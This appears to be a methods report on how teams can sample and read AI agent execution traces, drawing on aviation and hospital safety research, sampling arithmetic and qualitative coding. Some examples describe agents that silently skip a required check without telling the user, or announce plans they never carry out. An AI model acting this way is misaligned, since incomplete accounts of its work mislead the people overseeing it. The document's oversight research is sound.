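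The analyst needed the successful runs to discover this, but a count was enough, although it would not separate safe substitutions from risky ones.

The case for studying successes is therefore stronger than the case for studying them in detail. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves recommend looking broadly at many frequent events over analysing single severe events in depth. They want detail because adjustments depend on local and sometimes fleeting conditions, such as a nurse's headache or a dispute between two departments that day, and a record of outcomes leaves these conditions out.

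Leveson (2020) objects in *Safety III* that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If so, Safety-II is less of a departure than its supporters suggest, but organisations could still be neglecting ordinary work. Hollnagel and colleagues present the two approaches as complementary and accept that people can treat most harmful events as relatively simple failures.

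They also limit the argument to systems that include people. They accept that a technological component either works or fails, and think technology can run on its own only if its surroundings are completely specified and nothing unexpected happens. An AI agent is technology, but nobody has completely specified the websites, files and requests it deals with, and it changes its steps in response to them. Agents therefore need to adjust their work for the same reason people do, though they may not do it as sensibly as experienced staff.

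### What researchers learned from ordinary flights

Airlines have a practical reason to study success, because the better they become at preventing accidents, the fewer accidents they have to learn from (Flight Safety Foundation, *LAO Concept Note 1*, 2022). *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) cites an estimate that pilots step in to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II* (Billman, Hobbs and colleagues) surveyed two groups of 25 and 65 airline pilots about normal flights and found that relatively few flights had gone exactly to plan.

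A NASA project came closest to the problem of reading agent traces because it combined automatic recordings with interviews. For *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) asked 21 pilots to describe an unexpected event on a routine flight. They also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. Nine of the controllers said that at least once a week they made decisions that written procedures didn't specify, and seven of those nine said they did so at least daily.

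All 12 controllers had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what went well. They regarded adapting to routine problems as "what they get paid to do". So the people who know most about everyday adjustments may leave them out of reports because they seem too ordinary. MITRE's *Assessing Resilience Human Variability Within Aviation Safety* (2024) covers 1,700 reports of aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway when they shouldn't have been. It similarly concludes that the actions that prevent collisions often go unnoticed.

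The NASA researchers then looked for adjustments in flight recorder data. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range to check them, but they can choose when to do it. On 980 departures from Barcelona, pilots did 48.8% of these checks at a single turn on the way to the runway and 67.7% at one of five turns, a pattern that can only be seen across many flights.

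The recordings didn't show why pilots did the check where they did. At the most popular turn, pilots could probably see the runway and estimate when they would take off, and they no longer had to think about the route. Pilots who did the check elsewhere may have been waiting in a queue or taxiing unusually fast. Holbrook and colleagues concluded that researchers need accounts from the people involved to understand why they acted as they did, and suggested interviewing pilots who use the airport.

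Statistical methods also helped the team find recoveries. They trained a model on 500 flights that were going too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down and 500 that were not. In some of the normal flights, the model detected an early pattern that often led to excessive speed, followed by a change that made excessive speed less likely. In one, the pilot had selected an unusually high speed and then reduced it. The recorder captured both settings but not why the pilot had been flying faster than usual or what prompted the change.

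American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) describes 100 flights with trained observers on the flight deck. The team extracted 2,052 examples of useful behaviour, such as sharing knowledge or asking the other pilot for help. In 58% of cases, the observers recorded no outside pressure, such as bad weather, that might have prompted the behaviour. A scanner that looked only for recoveries from errors would miss the equivalent behaviour in agents, such as checking a file's format before using it.

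The totals also showed, unexpectedly for the airline, that crews displayed the fewest of these behaviours when the first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring. Part of the difference came from a coding rule that always listed the captain as the pilot flying while the aircraft was on the ground, where observers recorded 44% of the behaviours. The airline separated the airborne examples, compared them with another set of observations and interviewed pilots. The interviews produced similar findings, but the airline was still investigating why first officers so rarely asked for input when they were flying.

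Observers had to learn to notice good adjustments. Two who had previously carried out audits based on threats and errors took about six months to start doing so reliably. *How Do Different Knowledge Frameworks Help Us Learn From Aviation Line Observations* (Mumaw, Billman and Holbrook, 2021) notes that most line observation programmes have focused on safety problems and the unsafe events that follow. Analysts who have spent years debugging agents might need a similar amount of time to learn to notice good adjustments.

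These projects show that researchers can find and record adjustments in ordinary work, but not that flights became safer as a result. Accidents are already so rare that an improvement in safety would be hard to measure.

### What a useful record contains

Holbrook and colleagues adapted a six-element framework to organise what pilots and controllers told them. An analyst could look for each element in an agent trace.

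| Element | What the analyst wants to know | Where a trace might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | How did the agent deal with the situation? | Tool calls |
| Objective | What was it trying to achieve, and did any aims conflict? | Instructions and recorded reasoning |
| Context | What conditions was it working under? | Tool results and error messages |
| Resources | Which tools and knowledge made the strategy possible? | List of available tools, earlier results |
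| Capability | Did it anticipate a problem, monitor for one, respond or learn? | Order of events |
| Interactions | Who else took part? | Messages from users and other agents |

A label such as "recovered from a tool error" keeps part of the strategy and a little of the context. That may be enough to count recoveries, but it won't help a team decide whether to encourage a particular workaround, because the workaround might depend on a permission or program that other agents lack.

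### How incident databases lose context

Hospitals have long turned detailed accounts into database entries. Waring (2009), in *Constructing and re-constructing narratives of patient safety*, studied how staff at a large British teaching hospital talked about safety events. Their stories conveyed emotion and a shared sense of responsibility. Reporting forms with tick boxes and fixed categories reduced the stories to what Waring calls "narrow narratives", which risk managers then reworked to fit their own assumptions about learning.

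The people doing the work may prefer a less tidy record. For *Incident reporting schemes and the need for a good story*, Rooksby, Gerry and Smith (2007) interviewed anaesthetists at five British hospitals. The anaesthetists' departments had traditionally used a one-page form with a few categories and up to half the page for free text. Colleagues discussed the reports at meetings, where the writer often retold what happened. Newer hospital-wide forms relied much more on categories, and one asked for "clear, one sentence 'good' and 'bad' facts".

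At one hospital, managers banned the departmental forms, and an anaesthetist said reporting fell to about 10% of its previous level. The new forms were badly designed and staff received little feedback, so the loss of free text can't explain the whole fall. An improved hospital-wide system later worked well. It used forms the anaesthetists recognised, and staff again discussed reports at meetings.

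Aviation databases have similar gaps. Holbrook and colleagues found that NASA's reporting system had 14 categories for the type of problem and 17 for its main cause, but only four for what a controller did about it. The controllers they interviewed suggested 16 more, such as checking what a pilot intended to do. Even with a longer list, analysts would need to know the circumstances to judge whether an action was good. Abandoning a take-off, for example, is sometimes safer than continuing and sometimes more dangerous. If analysts label an action as good because the flight ended well, they may teach people to repeat a risky action that happened to work.

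Protecting people's privacy creates another gap. A US system for sharing aviation safety data often removes the airline's name and the time of the flight. This protects pilots and companies from punishment, but it prevents researchers from matching a report to other records of the same flight. A team that removes identifiers from agent traces could similarly lose the link between a run and the test result or user complaint that followed.

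Large collections can still be useful if they keep people's own words. In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to criticism of reporting systems, a research group says it developed a way to learn from more than 50,000 free-text reports from general practices and other primary care services. Matthews (2023) used language-processing software to find categories of positive behaviour in aviation reports. Software that condenses text can therefore help people learn about success as well as failure, if someone wrote down the relevant details.

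### Do these findings apply to AI agents?

Few studies have applied these ideas to agents. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) observes that most work on traces has focused on debugging, evaluation and diagnosing failures, and it aims to generate explanations for users. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) cites Hollnagel's book on Safety-II, but it proposes metrics for agents that act through a physical or simulated body and does not study how agents usually do ordinary work.

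Some researchers examine the process as well as the result. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), a study of agents that fix software bugs, groups similar actions by different agents under names such as "Provide Context" and checks the resulting workflows against each agent's code and documentation. This makes it possible to compare agents, but someone studying normal work would also want to know where the agents departed from the documented workflow. Hollnagel and colleagues call this the difference between "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done".

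With so little direct evidence, the case for keeping detail depends on how well it stands up to four objections.

**A team that keeps its full traces can return to them with a new question.** A hospital database doesn't allow this, because nobody can recover what a nurse left off a form three years ago. But analysts still need a reason to look at the traces, and even then they may overlook what is there, as people did with the rejected options in the Atlas study's ordinary transcripts.

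**Counts across many traces show variation that no single trace can.** The evidence from aviation largely supports this. One Barcelona departure would not have shown where pilots usually do their checks. Similarly, someone who reads 20 traces has only a 2% chance of seeing an adjustment that occurs in one run in a thousand. However, someone must first develop the categories to count, and people may not apply them in the same way. When four American Airlines observers classified behaviours from the same written reports, all four chose the same behaviour only 27% of the time, though the two experienced observers agreed on nearly everything. After the team wrote a codebook with examples, new observers' classifications needed correcting only about 15% of the time.

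The team also had to return to its written descriptions when a category proved too broad. The most common behaviour was giving the other pilot new information, which the team split by whether the information changed the plan or confirmed it. They could not have done this from the totals alone. Counts are better for measuring how common an adjustment is, but analysts need at least some of the original detail to define the adjustment and correct the definition later.

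**An agent's variation may be chance.** Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs can differ even in identical circumstances, and what looks like clever adaptation may be luck. Unlike aviation researchers, people who study agents can check this by restarting a run repeatedly with one condition changed, as in the Docent experiments.

Suppose an agent converts a spreadsheet to plain text after discovering that a package is missing. An analyst restarts the run 20 times with the package missing and 20 times with it installed. If the agent converts the file in 16 of the runs without the package and one of the runs with it, the agent is almost certainly responding to the missing package. If the counts are eight and seven, the missing package probably has little to do with the conversion. The analyst needs the detailed trace to choose the restart point and the condition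 to change, but needs only the counts to interpret the results.

Chance variation can also be worth studying. If an agent checks its totals in half of its runs for no apparent reason, its developers might want to make it do so routinely. But they should not describe the check as a response to circumstances, or assume that the agent will check its totals when doing so matters most.

**Most individual steps teach nothing, but it is hard to know which ones to discard.** Even projects devoted to normal work discard some material. American Airlines removed 110 of its first 1,556 entries because they showed pilots simply following standard procedures. But the controllers thought their own adjustments were too ordinary to report, and an agent or summariser trained to report results may leave out the same kind of detail.

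Analysts don't need to read every trace to deal with this. If an adjustment occurs in 10% of runs, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen traces has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Reading a modest number of traces in full can therefore reveal common adjustments, and the team can condense most of the rest. This doesn't help with rare adjustments, and it assumes that readers recognise an adjustment when they see one.

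### Ways to keep context

Three approaches let teams keep different parts of the context without asking everyone to read whole traces. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these approaches helps analysts learn how agents usually work.

| Approach | What it preserves | What researchers have tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link every claim in a summary to a step | Evidence for what the summary includes | Whether people and software can check results | Omissions have no link |
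| Record alternatives and reasons | Choices that the agent noted, including rejected options | How well researchers felt they understood a run | Depends on what the agent records |
| Keep whole successful traces as cases | Order, conditions and small adjustments | Staff views of similar practices in hospitals | A memorable case may not be typical |

Links are the easiest to add to existing summaries. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite tools that connect an agent's claims to evidence in its trace, including one that records the supporting tool result as the agent writes each claim. But people who reviewed web agents with such links still misjudged nearly half of the wrong answers. They could use the links to check what was in the justification, but not to find what was missing from it.

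A tool could also list the steps that no claim mentions, but that list would be nearly as long as the trace, because the average self-report leaves out about nine in ten actions. The links between claims and actions can also be wrong, especially if a language model chooses them.

American Airlines used a simpler link. Its analysts often extracted one behaviour from a longer sequence, so they added a note to its description saying it was connected to others. Each entry in a database of agent behaviours could similarly include the run, the step numbers and a sentence about what came before. An analyst who found an interesting workaround in a table could then see, for example, that it followed three failed attempts.

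Atlas records alternatives and reasons, which could supply what the flight recorders lacked. Before building it, Suh and colleagues interviewed researchers, some of whom had already tried something similar. One kept a file of research aims that the agent had to consult at every review, and another built a system that linked each task to its original specification so people could compare the two.

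Asking a language model to work out the agent's intentions after the run is less reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 50 passages from coding sessions and found that 33 of the 171 planned steps a model had listed were not in the agent's text. Some came from plans the agent was describing, not proposing. Notes made during the run avoid this mistake but may leave out routine adjustments, as the controllers' reports did.

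Whole cases preserve the most detail, and the anaesthetists' meetings are a reasonable model for using them. A team could read a successful run together and discuss which adjustments were sensible and which were lucky. The people who wrote the agent's instructions could explain what they had expected, and those who knew the task could point out what a general reader would miss.

Maintaining such a collection may be harder than starting it. Rooksby and colleagues built an online system for sharing interesting reports between hospitals. Anaesthetists liked it and found the reports useful, but it did not outlast the project. It had nobody to promote it and perhaps too few useful reports.

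People can also learn the wrong lesson from good stories. Sanne (2008), in *Incident reporting or storytelling*, found that railway technicians' stories about accidents and near misses emphasised vigilance and personal responsibility at the expense of wider causes. If an agent cleverly works around a missing package, for example, a team that collects impressive recoveries could similarly admire the workaround and overlook its cause. Recording how often the same problem occurs in other runs would show whether to teach agents the workaround or install the package.

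## How can a team decide which traces people should read?

Reading whole runs can reveal adjustments that nobody has thought to count, but a team can do it for only a small share of its traces. Suppose a company's agents produce 20,000 traces a week. Two analysts each have 30 hours a week for reading, and a trace takes 15 minutes:

2 × 30 hours × 4 traces an hour = 240 traces, or 1.2% of the week's total

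Fifteen minutes is quick. TRAIL's annotators took twice as long over a GAIA trace, and at their pace the analysts would read only 120.

Hospitals have worked within similar limits. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish team that searched 20 randomly chosen patient records a month for signs of harm. Two nurses spent at most 20 minutes on each record, then made the final decision with a physician. In four years the team read 960 records, or about 0.75% of eligible admissions.

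### What a random sample can reveal

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of all traces, the chance that *n* randomly chosen traces include at least one example is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a behaviour in one trace per thousand, this gives 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21%. Around 20 of the week's traces contain the behaviour, but the analysts will probably see none of them. Rearranging the formula gives the number of traces needed for a 95% chance:

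*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| How common the behaviour is | Chance of at least one in 240 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | About 30,000 |

Three thousand traces would take the two analysts twelve and a half weeks.

These chances apply only if the reader always recognises the behaviour. Van Rijnsoever (2017) points out in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, a simulation of sample sizes for interviews and documents, that the chance of observing something also depends on the researcher's ability to spot it. If the analysts recognise a one-in-a-thousand behaviour only half the time, their chance of finding it falls from 21% to 11%. Even with perfect recognition, they have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing it twice, so they will rarely be able to compare two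 examples.

The rule of thumb for estimating a scanner's misses (3 ÷ *n*) works here too. If 240 random traces contain no example of a behaviour, it could still occur in up to about 1.25% of traces, or 250 a week. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

A random sample is much better at revealing common patterns than rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed traces into 11 categories with 26 more specific labels, then checked how many of the categories and labels would appear in smaller samples. Fifty traces covered all 11 categories and 81% of the labels, 200 covered 92% of the labels, and 2,000 covered 99%. The labels that took longest to appear included misread tool results and agents that refused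 to revise a mistaken view. The researchers had already labelled these traces, so analysts who start without categories would probably need to read more.

### Six ways to choose

A team can find some rare behaviours sooner by choosing traces deliberately, but each way of choosing makes some kinds of trace more likely to be picked than others.

| Way of choosing | What it is good for | Bias |
|---|---|---|
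| At random | Estimating how common something is, and finding problems nobody expected | Usually misses rare behaviour |
| By type of task | Covering rare or high-stakes work | Distorts overall rates unless the team corrects for it |
| By scanner flag | Finding more examples of a known behaviour | Favours what the scanner already recognises |
| By unusual length or cost | Finding loops, wasted work and possible shortcuts | Tends to select failures |
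| By user complaint | Finding problems that mattered to somebody | Misses whatever users did not notice or report |
| Pairs of similar runs with different outcomes | Suggesting what made the difference | Leaves out tasks that always succeed or always fail |

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) compared three ways of choosing traces from τ-bench, which includes the airline tasks discussed earlier. They chose 100 traces at random, 100 from conversations with at least ten customer messages, and 100 using simple rules based on signs such as repeated tool calls or a customer rephrasing a request. Three annotators, who did not know how each trace had been chosen, judged whether it would give a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

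| | Random | Long conversations | Behavioural signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful traces | 54% | 74% | 82% |
| Failed runs in the sample | 37% | 70% | 52% |
| Useful traces among successful runs | 41% | 50% | 67% |

Much of the advantage of choosing long conversations came from selecting more failures. When Chen and colleagues adjusted each sample to match the random sample's mix of successes and failures, 63% of long conversations were useful, compared with 78% of traces with behavioural signs. The rules also take little compute because they need no language model. However, they miss runs in which the agent is fluent and makes steady progress but is wrong. The customers were simulated, so real ones might show different signs of trouble.

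Length can be more informative when a team looks at both the longest and shortest runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading unusually short successes as well as runs that nearly reached their step limit, which may have had faulty tools or a badly designed task. But Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, warn that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. For example, a run may be expensive only because the user supplied a very long document.

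User complaints are a poor guide to what else is going wrong. In the Swedish hospital, Rutberg and colleagues found 271 cases of harm in the 960 records. The hospital's voluntary reporting system contained only 17 of them (6.3%), although it had received almost 25,000 reports over the same four years. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review that put the figure at about 4%. Most of these reports probably came from staff, so the percentages may not apply to agent users. But users face an additional obstacle to reporting problems because they often see only the result. In the earlier example, the agent never mentioned that it had skipped the comparison with the bank statement, so the shop owner would have had no reason to complain about it.

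Choosing by task type ensures that the analysts see unusual work. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations but deserve much more than 5% of the reading. The team then has to weight its results. Suppose an agent skips a required check in 2% of coding tasks and 20% of refund requests, and refunds make up 5% of all tasks. An analyst who read equal numbers of each would find an average rate of 11%. The true rate is:

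0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

Scanner flags are useful for collecting examples of a known behaviour, provided that the team allows for false alarms. A team can also look for traces on which several models disagree. *AgentSim* (2026), which describes a system for producing traces of agents searching for information, has several models propose or revise each step and calculates:

disagreement = 1 − (models choosing the most popular action ÷ all models)

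A person reviews a step if the models' disagreement score is above 0.4. With three models, a two-to-one split scores 0.33 and isn't reviewed, while three different answers score 0.67 and go to a reviewer. This directs people to ambiguous steps, but not to mistakes that all the models share.

Comparing pairs of runs is the most direct way to look for what separates success from failure. Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing tasks whose scores vary widely across repeated attempts. Kirgis and colleagues used a related comparison to look for faulty airline tasks, picking out those that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two runs usually differ in many ways, though, so the first difference a reader notices may not be the cause of the different outcomes. Outside benchmarks, people seldom give an agent exactly the same task twice, so the team has to decide which runs are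 similar enough to compare.

### Why some successes should come from a random draw

All the targeted methods depend on a trace standing out, for example through an error, a complaint or an unusual cost. An ordinary success may have none of these, yet still contain the adjustments that people who study normal work want to find. Analysts also need ordinary successes to compare with failures.

The results from τ-bench suggest that randomly sampled successes are worth reading. Annotators found something useful in 26 of the 63 successful runs in the random sample, mostly subtle problems such as broken rules or inefficient use of tools. But annotators looking for improvements may overlook good work. Across all three samples, they judged 210 traces useful and gave "success exemplar" as the main reason for only five, none of them from the random sample. Their instructions allowed one reason per trace,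 so a run that combined a clever recovery with a minor mistake could easily have counted as a tool-use problem.

Analysts should read these traces in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some traces completely and only the start and end of others, so that analysts can cover more of them. Reading the start and end is reasonable for checking whether an agent understood its instructions and reported a result, but it would miss most retries and changes of plan, which tend to happen in between.

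### How to read them

Social scientists have long had to analyse interviews without knowing in advance what will matter. In grounded theory, which Glaser and Strauss introduced in 1967, researchers develop categories from the material instead of starting with a list. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to traces in three stages. Open coding means writing short notes about what happens at particular steps. Axial coding means grouping the notes into categories and looking for connections between them, and theoretical coding means combining the categories into an overall account.

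For the shop agent, an open note might read "step 11: can't open the bank statement, moves on, doesn't tell the owner". After reading several similar notes, the analysts might create a category for required checks that an agent skips when it lacks access. If they had started with a category called "tool error", they could have filed step 11 there and missed the more important problem, that the agent skipped a required check.

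*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends annotating at least 30 traces by hand before asking an AI agent for suggestions, because the agent's early guesses can bias the reader. Husain and Shankar are mainly interested in failures, so their advice needs some changes for studying normal work. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) suggests that beginners record the first failure in each trace, because it may have caused the later ones. Someone studying normal work should keep reading past that failure and record how the agent recovered, along with any useful checks it made without being asked.

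In *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products for users, one researcher first read some of the traces without preset categories, noting where the agent departed from the user's request. The researcher then wrote a codebook and used it to label all 200 traces. Software recorded simple facts, such as which products the agent had looked at, while the researcher made judgments, such as why the agent stopped searching. A second researcher reviewed the labels, and the two discussed their disagreements. They used the reading only to generate ideas, and tested each type of failure in a separate controlled analysis.

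A second reader is most useful when they work independently, since they may notice things the first one missed. In *AgentSim*, two people annotate 10% of the items and then settle any differences. Husain and Shankar prefer to put one expert in charge of the notes, which keeps the categories consistent but makes that person's blind spots harder to detect. The three τ-bench annotators differed in how many of the same 300 traces they judged useful, from 57% to 74%. When all three judged a trace useful, though, they usually agreed on the reason.

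The analysts also need to know when they can stop looking for new categories. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a simple measure for interviews:

share of new information = new themes in the latest batch ÷ themes in the first batch

Researchers stop when a new batch adds no more than 5% as many categories as the first batch produced or, for a stricter test, when it adds none. If the first 30 traces produced 20 categories and the next 30 added one, the figure would be 5%. Guest and colleagues stress that meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that nothing important remains to be found.

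They tested first batches of four to six interviews and later batches of two or three, which are too small for most collections of traces. Interviewers usually ask everybody about the same subject, while agents may do thousands of unrelated tasks. If one trace in ten contained something new, the chance of finding nothing new would be 73% in three traces (0.9³) and 4% in 30. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 traces and continuing until new ones no longer add a type of failure or change an existing one. A cautious team could require two batches of 30 in a row without a new category, and apply the rule separately to very different types of task.

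At that point, the analysts can start using the categories to count, but they still need to keep reading. They should go back to reading whole traces and taking open-ended notes if many runs end up under "other", if the two readers begin to disagree, or if one category contains both sensible and careless behaviour. AutoTraceGT, a system built by Lu and colleagues, adds, merges and splits categories as it processes traces. In one set of traces, it found agents that announced a change of plan and never carried it out. An existing list made by people had no category for this because it classified each problem as either planning or action.

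AutoTraceGT also records whether each category appears in successes, failures or both, which could help analysts find routine adjustments that sometimes go wrong. It is better used to help people read traces than to replace their reading. Its categories covered 73% to 91% of the failure types on three human-written lists, but on GAIA they matched the human explanation for only 58% of individual traces.

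### Dividing the 240 traces

Once the team has a first set of categories, it could divide the week's reading as follows.

| Purpose | Readings |
|---|---|
| Random traces from the whole week, read in full | 100 |
| Scanner flags | 40 |
| Extra traces from rare or high-stakes types of task | 30 |
| Ten pairs of similar runs with different outcomes | 20 |
| Second, independent readings of random traces | 20 |
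| Unusually long, short or expensive runs | 15 |
| User complaints | 15 |
| Total | 240 |

Because 20 of these are second readings, the analysts would see 220 different traces.

No study seems to have tested a mixed budget like this, or measured whether it helps people learn how agents usually work. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they measured usefulness to developers and compared the methods separately. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much current practice comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. The exact numbers in the table are therefore judgements, although the arithmetic partly supports the largest share.

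If 90% of runs succeed, 100 random traces will include about 90 successes. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including any given behaviour that occurs in at least 3% of traces. After 30 weeks, the analysts will have read 3,000 random traces, which have the same chance of including a one-in-a-thousand behaviour if the agents have not changed. Many of the random traces will be ones that no scanner flagged, so reading them also provides a small check on what the scanners miss.

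At the rates from τ-bench, 100 random traces a week would give developers 54 useful ones, compared with 82 if the team chose them by behavioural signs. A random sample can, however, reveal unexpected behaviour and show how common it is. A team that only wants to fix faults might reasonably choose fewer random traces, but it should still keep some in every batch, as Husain and Shankar advise, because its existing signals may not pick up new kinds of failure.

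Ten hours is enough to check forty flags at 15 minutes each, but most flags take less time. If an analyst can judge a flag in three minutes by reading the surrounding steps, ten hours will cover 200. Pairs need more care, and ten are enough to suggest explanations that the team can test by running the agents again. Very long traces could exceed their share of the time, so the analysts should budget in hours. They should also include some suspiciously short successes. Complaints get a small share because they cover so few of the problems, but the team should read any report of serious harm immediately, regardless of the budget.

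The same applies to scanner flags for dangerous actions, and the analysts should take any extra time these need from the other categories. They should also record how they found each trace, and use only the random ones to estimate how common a behaviour is, unless they weight the rest to correct for how they were selected. Even then, an estimate based on 100 random traces a week could rise from 10% to 17% by chance, so small weekly changes are weak evidence that the behaviour has become more or less common.

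In the first week, the team has no categories and little reason to trust its scanners, so it should spend nearly all its time reading random traces and covering a range of task types. It should do the same for a while whenever it changes the agent's model or harness, because the new agent may succeed and fail in ways the old categories don't describe.
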